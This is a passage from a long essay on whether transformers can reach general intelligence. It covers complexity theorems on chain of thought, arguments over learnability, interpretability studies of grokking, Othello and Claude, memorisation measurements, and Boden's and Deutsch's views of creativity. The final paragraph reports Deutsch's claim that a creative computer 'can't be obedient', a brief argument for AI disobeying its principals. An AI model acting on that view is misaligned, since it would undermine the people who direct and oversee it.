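Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as language models do whenever they produce more than one token. Such a model could write down the ball's position after each swap. It would then need only the last position and the next swap to work out the new position, however long the list was.

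Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. What a transformer can compute depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

| Intermediate steps | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Nothing outside L, the problems solvable with memory that grows as log n |
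| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute, including the position of the ball |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each intermediate token records one step of the machine. To find out what is written on the current square of the tape, the transformer uses attention to look back to the last step at which the machine wrote there. So t tokens are enough for t steps of the machine. In the other direction, an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer in a time that grows roughly as t² + n². In symbols, with the tilde meaning that logarithmic factors are ignored:

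TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ T̃IME(t² + n²)

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) still starts from these bounds.

The construction requires an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest. It also needs a slightly generalised way of normalising the vectors, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. The upper limits hold without the special attention and normalisation. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found that chain of thought also lets transformers with finite precision solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need more and more layers. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

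Polynomial time can still be impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n³ steps means generating a billion tokens, which would take almost four months at 100 tokens a second. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably infeasible in practice.

External memory removes the one-pass limit in another way. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at Google and the University of Alberta, connected a trained language model to a memory that it could read and write. With suitable prompts and no change to the model's weights, the combined system simulated a universal Turing machine. Unlike the proofs about chain of thought, this result applies to a model that had actually been trained. The result assumes that the memory can grow without limit and that the model always responds correctly to the prompts.

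But universality in this sense is easy to achieve. The machine Schuurmans simulated has only 15 internal states and two symbols, so a short table of rules could have replaced the language model. His result shows that an architectural limit on the network does not apply to a system with memory, but it gives no reason to think the system is intelligent.

Likewise, a proof that some setting of the weights can solve a problem doesn't show that gradient descent will find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal choose the weights in their proofs by hand. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, translates well-known sceptical arguments into the terms of complexity theory and finds that a surprising number of them are really about what models can learn. For example, he thinks LeCun's claim that language models lack models of the world is best read as a claim about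 learning, because a large enough network could represent a model of the world.

### Whether learning from human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no feasible method of learning from data could produce human-like intelligence. They are willing to assume that cognition is a form of computation, so they accept that some program behaves as people do. Their claim is that nobody could find one in a reasonable time.

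They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of situations and of what people do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that people might show in that situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The program has to beat guessing by a margin, ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer only needs a non-negligible chance of producing such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

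They compare it with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which every sample is a string of n bits with a label, 0 or 1. We know in advance that either some efficient program of limited size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which. This sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, given standard assumptions in complexity theory. The argument then goes like this:

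1. Suppose a fast method could solve AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance by more than a negligible margin, a perfect program exists. Otherwise, it doesn't.
5. So the fast method would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

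Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human-like in casual tests but will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the second step is not limited to human behaviour, which AI-by-Learning was supposed to be about. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including one whose labels come from a cryptographic function designed to look random. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail on those samples. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew.

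Guerzhoy argues that the proof has gone wrong because its mathematics would be unchanged if human behaviour were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it years ago. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ImageNet is a limited task, whereas their theorem is about what happens as situations get more complex. But Guerzhoy also applies the proof to a simpler task, telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below a certain value. The proof would make this intractable too, although it stays easy however large the images get.

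Guerzhoy also considers a way to repair the proof. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps human behaviour includes the outputs of functions that nobody can learn from examples. He answers that people usually need pen and paper to carry out complicated algorithms. The learning problem may be hard only because the data leave out what they wrote down, and including it may make the problem much easier. It is also far from clear that people can execute every algorithm, and the ones they do use may appear in the training data as code.

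Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Proving that any one distribution is intractable to learn also faces a more basic difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that some program behaves like a person. A method that simply printed that program would solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour without looking at any data. Nobody knows what such a method should print, and finding out may be beyond us. But showing that it is beyond us would require facts about human behaviour and the available learning methods, rather than a proof that learning in general is hard. The no-free-lunch theorems are also about learning in general, so they have the same limitation.

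Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper.

### A planning task that next-token training fails to teach

LeCun and others have worried that small errors will accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a passage of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that these are errors in carrying out a plan. A model may make them even if it has learned to predict each token very well, and software that checks its work and backtracks might correct them. Bachmann and Nagarajan instead look for a case in which next-token training fails to teach the model the plan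 in the first place.

Their task uses a graph shaped like a star, with several paths leading out from a central point. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start and a goal at the end of one path. It has to write out the path from the start to the goal. For example:

- **Connections:** 9→4, 7→3, 3→12, 7→9
- **Start and goal:** 7 and 4
- **Answer:** 7, 9, 4

The easy way is to work backwards. Only 9 leads to 4, and only 7 leads to 9. But during training, the model receives the correct earlier tokens whenever it predicts the next one. Given 7 and 9, it can find 4 by looking for the connection that starts with 9, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

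The cheat works for every point except the first one after the start, where the model has to choose a path. To choose correctly, it must trace the whole path back from the goal, but it no longer gets useful feedback on the steps in between. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to find the one correct combination out of 100,000, and almost every partly correct combination would do no better than guessing.

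Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 of these graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape their accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of paths, meaning they picked a path at random. When given a randomly chosen first point, the models nearly always followed the path from that point to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

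The same architectures learned the task when they were trained to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. Some also learned easier versions in the original order when they had to predict the whole path during training without seeing the earlier answer tokens. So the failure came from training, and no theorem about what transformers can compute would have revealed it.

Later work has made the failure look less general. Arvid Frydenlund reported later in 2024 that models could learn the task with ordinary next-token training if the setup was changed, for instance by showing the models the same graph with different goals. In 2025 Edward Hu and colleagues solved it with a transformer trained to predict both the token that follows a given beginning and the token that comes before a given ending. A model with a chain of thought could also write the path backwards and then reverse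 it. It would still have to learn to do this, and reinforcement learning can reward the method only if the model sometimes tries it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. A novelist may decide on a character's past before writing the opening conflict but reveal that past only later. A model trained on the finished novel could learn to write a resolution that fits everything before it, without learning to plan the opening around the character's past. Their conjecture is plausible, but language models are also trained on other text, including outlines and discussions of how writers plan.

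### Which limits would also apply to people

The one-pass theorem applies to a bare network that has to answer immediately. People have a similar limitation. A neuron needs several milliseconds to respond to others, so a person who answers within half a second has time for perhaps a hundred steps in sequence, although vast numbers of neurons work at once. Someone asked to name the ball's position half a second after glancing at a list of 1,000 swaps would have to guess.

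The comparison isn't exact, because activity in the brain can circulate for as long as a person keeps thinking, whereas a transformer has to produce more tokens to get more steps. But a deployed language model usually can produce more tokens, and many can also run programs and store notes. The theorem about a single pass therefore doesn't limit such a system as a whole. The system is still subject to the limits on any computer with the same time and memory. If P and NP are different, for instance, it can't quickly solve every large scheduling problem, though no person is known to be able to do that either.

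If the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues showed that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn, it would be hard to explain how children learn it. A child learns to behave like other people partly by watching them, with the help of whatever structure the brain inherits. That inherited structure does not remove the difficulty, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is computation and let their engineer use any method, including one that starts with the same structure.

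Guerzhoy makes a similar argument about evolution. If producing creatures capable of human language is intractable for any physical process, then either P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe, or our species arose by an exponentially unlikely accident. Evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success does not contradict the theorem about learning. But van Rooij and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable.

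Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, avoid this problem by distinguishing people from anything a computer could model. They argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems, and no achievable model can capture how such systems behave in an open-ended environment. They also reject the principle, on which Deutsch relies, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Their argument is therefore not specific to transformers, and adding tools or memory would not answer it.

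But a system can match a person's ability without modelling the person. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human champion, although it could not predict what a given champion will do next. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that chess has fixed rules, while most of life does not. To prove impossibility that way, they would have to show that acting competently in an open-ended world requires the kind of model they say nobody can build, even though people act competently in that world without predicting it very well.

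## What researchers find inside trained models

Since no known theorem rules out general intelligence in every setting of the weights, a sceptic has to look at the settings that training produced. Interpretability researchers do this by reading and altering a network's activity, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input. If they can work out a fact from the activity, such as where a piece is on a game board, the activity contains that fact, but the network might not use it. To find out, they change the part of the activity that seems to represent the fact and see whether the output changes accordingly.

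### Addition by rotation

The networks that researchers understand best are tiny. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37 because the count starts again at 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got these right but did badly on the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

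Nobody had given the network a method. When Nanda and colleagues examined its weights, they found that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a number a and a frequency k, the angle is ka/113 of a full turn, and the network represents it by its cosine and sine. Take k = 14. The number 100 becomes 1,400/113 turns, and dropping the whole turns leaves 44/113, or about 140.2°. The number 50 becomes 22/113 of a turn, or about 70.1°. The network combines the two with a formula from school trigonometry:

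cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y ≈ (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) ≈ −0.864

A matching formula gives the sine. Together they fix the angle of the sum, 66/113 of a turn. The network then scores every possible answer c by how closely its angle agrees with this one:

score = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is 1 for the right answer, 37. But with k = 14 the number 45 lands only about 3° away and scores 0.998, so a single frequency barely separates them. The network uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. (It weights the frequencies somewhat differently, which the table ignores.)

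| Frequency k | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. When they removed the five frequencies, its performance fell to chance, and when they instead removed the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly. They also found that grokking was less sudden than it looked. The rotation mechanism had grown gradually while the network still relied on stored answers, and accuracy jumped when a penalty on large weights removed those answers. The network therefore switched from using stored answers to calculating sums without any change in its architecture, data or objective.

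*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can do this kind of addition without relying on the trigonometric formulas. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network trained to add by generating images also learned the trigonometric method.

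Earlier studies concluded that networks multiply on such a clock by a messier method than they use for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the method only looked messy because those studies analysed the networks with a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the right tool, the method turns out to be simple. On a clock with seven hours, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 on this clock. The networks similarly reduce multiplication to addition. The earlier researchers knew the task and the architecture and could read every weight, but they still misdescribed the algorithm.

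### A board the network never saw

Adding on a clock is a narrow skill. Sceptics make a more interesting claim, that a network trained on sequences of symbols cannot represent what the symbols are about. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* using Othello, a board game in which a player captures discs by trapping them between two of their own. They trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares such as C5. They never gave the network the rules or a picture of the board, or told it that C4 is next to C5.

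After training, the network's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened with C5. On games that could not have been in its training data, this copy's top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained a probe, a small second network that predicts the contents of each square from the first network's activity. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so its accuracy depended on what the first network had learned. Next, they edited the activity until the probe reported a different state for one square, and checked which moves the network then predicted. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors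 per position when judged against the edited board. The average would have been 2.68 if the edits had had no effect. The network did just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce.

Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe to read the board because they tried to classify each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same network and found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move. This way of representing the board makes sense because the network has to predict moves for both sides. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiments to a range of language models.

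The Othello network refutes the claim that training on sequences can never produce a model of what the sequences describe. But an Othello board is much simpler than the world, and the moves and rules completely determine its state, whereas a newspaper leaves out much about the events it reports.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, are less impressed by probes, because a network may contain information that it doesn't use when it learns something new. They give each Othello board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on a few labelled games. If the network organises games by their boards, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. They repeat this with many arbitrary labellings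 to see which games the network treats as alike.

They found the network tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, rather than by the board itself. This fits what the training had rewarded. It doesn't contradict the editing experiment, because a network can use the board to find legal moves and still fail to use it for a new task. But it means the network's grasp of the board is less like a person's than the probe suggested.

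Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict orbits accurately, including orbits in systems it had not seen. They then trained it on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet at each point. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have predicted the forces well, since in Newton's theory the force explains the orbit. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers fitted a formula to them, they got a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different one for each part of the data they tried.

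This is good evidence that a network can predict something well without understanding it. Kepler also predicted orbits accurately without a law of gravitation. He worked out that planets move in ellipses, but nobody explained why until Newton's *Principia*, nearly 80 years after Kepler published the result.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the network had failed. The orbit model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the network therefore represented two neighbouring positions as no more alike than two at opposite ends of the solar system. It had to learn the geometry of space from scratch, and even after 20 billion tokens its internal map was badly distorted at small scales. Since gravity depends on distance, a network without a good map could hardly find the law of gravity.

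Liu and colleagues made three changes:

- They gave the network coordinates as continuous numbers, so that nearby positions started out similar.
- They added noise to the training examples, which taught the network to cope with its own small errors.
- They limited how far back it could look.

With the first two changes and a long history of positions as input, the network fitted an ellipse to the planet's path, as Kepler did. When the input was limited to the most recent positions, the network developed internal representations of Newton's forces. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions determine the next if the time between them is short, whereas fitting an ellipse takes more points.

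So nothing about transformers or prediction had made Newton's law unreachable. Liu and colleagues describe their changes as simple and general, and they are, but the researchers knew which law they hoped to find. A sceptic can fairly say that some of the physicist's insight went into the design. The result is therefore weak evidence that enough prediction will produce deep explanations unaided.

Networks that draw pictures give a further reason for caution. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley reported on pairs of small networks that produced practically the same image, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and his colleagues trained the other by gradient descent to copy that image. Changing a single weight in the bred network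 could open and close the skull's mouth while leaving it recognisably a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight mostly smeared the picture in ways that had little to do with its parts.

"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" describes the internal organisation of small networks, each trained to draw one image, as "fractured" and "entangled". It suggests that large models may have the same disorder, which might make them worse at creating and at learning new things, but it demonstrates the disorder only in the small networks. A language model has to handle a wide variety of text with the same weights, which may encourage tidier organisation, but we can't infer that tidiness from its good output.

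### What Anthropic found in Claude

Production models have too many weights for researchers to examine one by one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small commercial models. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million "features" replaced the original neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers traced which features led to a given output, then suppressed or inserted those features in the original model to check the explanation.

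For example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. When they replaced these with the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which suggests it was using the state to find the capital and not just recalling a memorised sentence. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one, so the model was reasoning and taking a shortcut at the same time.

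Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model writes one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

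Bachmann and Nagarajan had suspected that next-token training might fail to teach a model to plan a story. Planning one line of a couplet is much easier than planning a novel, and Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Still, the example shows that a system producing one token at a time can choose earlier tokens to suit a later one.

When Claude adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the total is near 92, while another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach that method, but Lindsey and colleagues did not find Claude using it.

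The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in contexts that don't look like arithmetic, such as when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998, which would not be expected if the model had merely memorised the citation.

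Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those explanations capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose to write about successes, so their examples show that these mechanisms exist in one model, but not how much of its behaviour works this way.

### Arithmetic by partial rules

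In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue that several other language models answer questions like 17 × 23 by combining many crude rules, rather than by recalling a stored answer or carrying out the multiplication. They found individual neurons that each follow one such rule, such as raising the score of every answer within a certain range when the numbers in the question suggest that range. No single rule gives the answer, but enough of them raise the score of the right number that it ends up with the highest score.

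In an invented example that uses the kinds of rules Nikankin and colleagues describe, three neurons could together pick out the answer to 226 − 68. One supports every number between 150 and 180, and another supports numbers that end in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. The third supports numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which singles out the correct answer, 158. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a problem, the models became much less accurate on it.

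They call this a "bag of heuristics", and it counts against the models because a collection of rules about ranges and endings has to grow with the size of the numbers, whereas somebody who knows how to carry can subtract numbers of any length. The same objection applies to the method that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. But people also do mental arithmetic with estimates and memorised tables, and write down the steps when the numbers get long. A model can write down steps too, in a chain of thought, but the experiments on single answers don't show whether it then follows them reliably.

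The clock-arithmetic network learned one compact method that worked for every sum, while a language model that had to learn arithmetic along with everything else learned something much more haphazard. Knowing only that a network was a transformer trained by gradient descent would not have been enough to predict which kind of method it would learn.

### Words that a model does not write

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They developed the Jacobian lens, a tool that identifies a pattern of activity for each token in the model's vocabulary. This pattern makes the model more likely to write that token, immediately or later, on average across a thousand sample texts. Researchers can then list the words that the activity at any point makes the model more likely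 to write.

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the rest of "crookedly". The model wrote only the sentence. In another experiment, they asked it to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

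These patterns make up only a small part of the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of a concept's representation that the lens could read accounted for about 6 or 7% of its variation. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. They argue that the model keeps a small set of concepts available for many purposes. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once the pattern for France is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

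When the researchers suppressed this part of the activity, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with the more complex kinds of reasoning that it normally does without writing anything down. In its summary, Anthropic rather grandly describes the model as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The tool detects only concepts that a single token can name, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on a model with public weights, so people outside Anthropic can at least check that the tool works on another model.

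The study is named after a theory of how the human brain makes information available for speech and reasoning, but its relevance here doesn't depend on that theory. The model can calculate 7 while copying a sentence about a painting, which would surprise someone who says it is only working out the next word. It can do this because its activity at one token also feeds into its predictions of later ones.

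### How much of the training text a model stores

Researchers can use measurements to test the popular version of the "stochastic parrot" claim, which is that models repeat what they have read. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated how much a transformer can memorise. They trained networks on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns, so a network must have stored anything it got right. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Networks trained on ordinary text memorised it until they ran out of room, then began to rely more on general patterns.

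If this figure held for the larger DeepSeek-V4, its 1.6 trillion weights could store about 5.8 trillion bits, or 0.17 bits for each of its 33 trillion training tokens. Even with excellent compression, ordinary text takes about three bits per token to store, so the model could hold only about 6% of its training text word for word. This is a rough extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues measured networks with at most 1.5 billion weights. But the gap between storage capacity and the size of the text is wide enough that most of what a model learns from its text can't be a copy of it.

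Six per cent of 33 trillion tokens is still a lot of text, and models don't store all texts equally. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, also in 2025, gave open models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would produce exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above one half for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. To reach one half over 50 tokens, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average, so it can't be guessing from the style. Cooper and colleagues found that the models had not memorised most of the books tested.

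The likely reason is that many web pages quote Harry Potter, so the same passages appear repeatedly in the training data. Anyone who wants to know whether a model copied a particular passage therefore has to check that passage. A high rate of copying also doesn't rule out other abilities in the same model.

### Whether anyone understands these models

Scientists still disagree about whether to say that we understand language models. The computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote in 2023 that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". A column in Communications of the ACM, which had published Welsh, disputed this. The columnist objected that research on explaining networks breaks them into separate features that can be put into words, and so assumes in advance what understanding them must look like. This worry about features is reasonable, since researchers in both the Othello and the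 multiplication studies had at first looked for the wrong ones.

Guest and colleagues hold that we understand neural networks because we built them. They add that "understanding" is not a technical term in this debate, and that people use it to sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious. Their concern about commercial motives has some basis, since Anthropic sells Claude and its own staff produced the most impressive findings about what goes on inside it. Outsiders can't repeat those experiments on Claude because the company doesn't publish its weights. But interpretability research is poorly suited to making AI seem mysterious, since it replaces "nobody knows" with claims that other people can check on open models.

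The neuroscientist David Marr separated three things one can know about a system: what problem it solves, what procedure it follows, and what physical or mathematical parts carry out the procedure. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement, because Guest and colleagues are talking about the problem and the parts, while people who say that nobody understands the models are usually talking about the procedure. Guest and colleagues also ask why we would understand a single unit but not thousands of them. The "exclusive or" network shows one reason, since its three units together do what none of them can do alone. The multiplication networks show another, since researchers could inspect every unit and still got the procedure wrong.

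Guest and colleagues allow that we may not understand the data a network has stored, but we may also not understand the methods it has learned. In the clock-arithmetic network, training removed the stored answers and left a method that also worked for sums that weren't in the training data.

Knowing how these networks were built therefore did not reveal which algorithms they would learn, but this does not show that the algorithms are intelligent. Each discovery has to be judged by what it shows the network can do. The edited Othello board and the planned rhyme make a model look more capable than the term "next-token predictor" suggests, while the nonsensical law of gravitation and the bag of heuristics make good performance look shallower than it seemed. Nobody has a list of the algorithms that a generally intelligent system would need, and nobody yet knows the algorithms behind most of what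 a large model does.

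## Whether new results show creativity

A trained network can learn a method that nobody programmed into it without producing anything new to the world. The clock-arithmetic network found its own way to add, but people already knew how to add. Results that nobody had before are better evidence of creativity. How strong that evidence is depends on what one means by creativity, and David Deutsch and the philosopher Margaret Boden mean very different things by it.

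### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In the second edition of *The Creative Mind* (2004), Boden distinguishes combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity, and considers how far computers could match each. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Shakespeare did when he compared sleep to someone knitting. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within an established style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, as when a composer writes a new fugue by the usual rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

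The history of geometry illustrates the last two. For some 2,000 years mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his other postulates. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed that the postulate was false, hoping to reach a contradiction, and proved strange theorems that he rejected as repugnant to the nature of straight lines. About a century later, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky accepted theorems much like his as the beginnings of a new geometry. Although some of their theorems were the same as his, Saccheri had explored the old space and they had transformed it.

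Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who works out for herself that two odd numbers always add up to an even one has been creative only in the first sense. Nobody doubts this if she has never seen the proof. It is much harder to be sure that a language model has been creative in this sense, because its training text may contain the proof many times.

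Computers have explored conceptual spaces for decades. Boden discusses AARON, a series of programs by the painter Harold Cohen that made original drawings in a style he had given them. The style changed only when Cohen rewrote the rules. Whether a result explores a conceptual space or transforms it depends on how one describes the space. If the space is all possible token sequences, then a language model, like AARON, only explores it, but so does every human author, including Lobachevsky, because everything they write is also in that space.

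### Creativity as explanation

Deutsch has a stricter standard. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations, and he says that every thinker, biological or artificial, must do this in fundamentally the same way. Thinkers guess, look for faults in the guess, and guess again. He argues that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can't replace the guessing, because it only adjusts or chooses among hypotheses that somebody has already supplied. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the rule is

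P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Suppose a detective has three suspects and gives each a probability of 1/3. Evidence can raise or lower these probabilities. But if the gardener is not on her list, his P(h) is 0. The rule leaves it at 0 whatever evidence she finds, so somebody has to think of adding him to the list.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* replies with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that begins with every hypothesis a computer could express and gives more weight to the simpler ones. The gardener is then on the list from the start, but so is every other hypothesis, and no computer could work through them all. The same participant says that creativity is "just search". Another answers that this is correct but unhelpful, like telling a physicist that dark matter is just physics. The second participant seems right,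 because anyone who explains something has reached a good guess after considering only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and a theory of creativity would have to explain how.

Deutsch suggests that people work from understanding. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview by the Dutch research organisation TNO, he says that a chess player tries to understand the position and then speculates, instead of going through the options one by one. In an example he gave Naval, somebody driving to work may wonder whether to make an aeroplane's wings out of paper, and an aeronautical engineer can reject the idea without building the plane.

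Two of Deutsch's other remarks about creativity seem to conflict. He holds that nobody can define it without confining it. But *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024), a blog post that quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, includes his prediction that programming creativity "will not be difficult" once we understand how it works. A program is at least as exact as a definition, so it is hard to see why a definition would confine creativity if a program wouldn't.

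His 2019 essay suggests an answer. He writes there that nobody could prove from the initial state of an artificial general intelligence what it would never think, short of running it. So an engineer could specify the process exactly and still leave its results open. This is a reasonable position, but it weakens his argument that formal systems are confined, since a language model's weights are also exact and also leave open a great deal about what it will write. (Being hard to predict is not enough for creativity either. Take any whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. Nobody has proved that repeating this always leads to 1, and nobody thinks the procedure is creative.)

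### Choosing problems and disobeying

In the conversation that Walker hosted, Steven Pinker suggested that people could ask a computer to find a new melody or a new cure without giving it any desire for freedom. Deutsch disagreed, saying that a computer "can't be obedient" if we want it to be creative.

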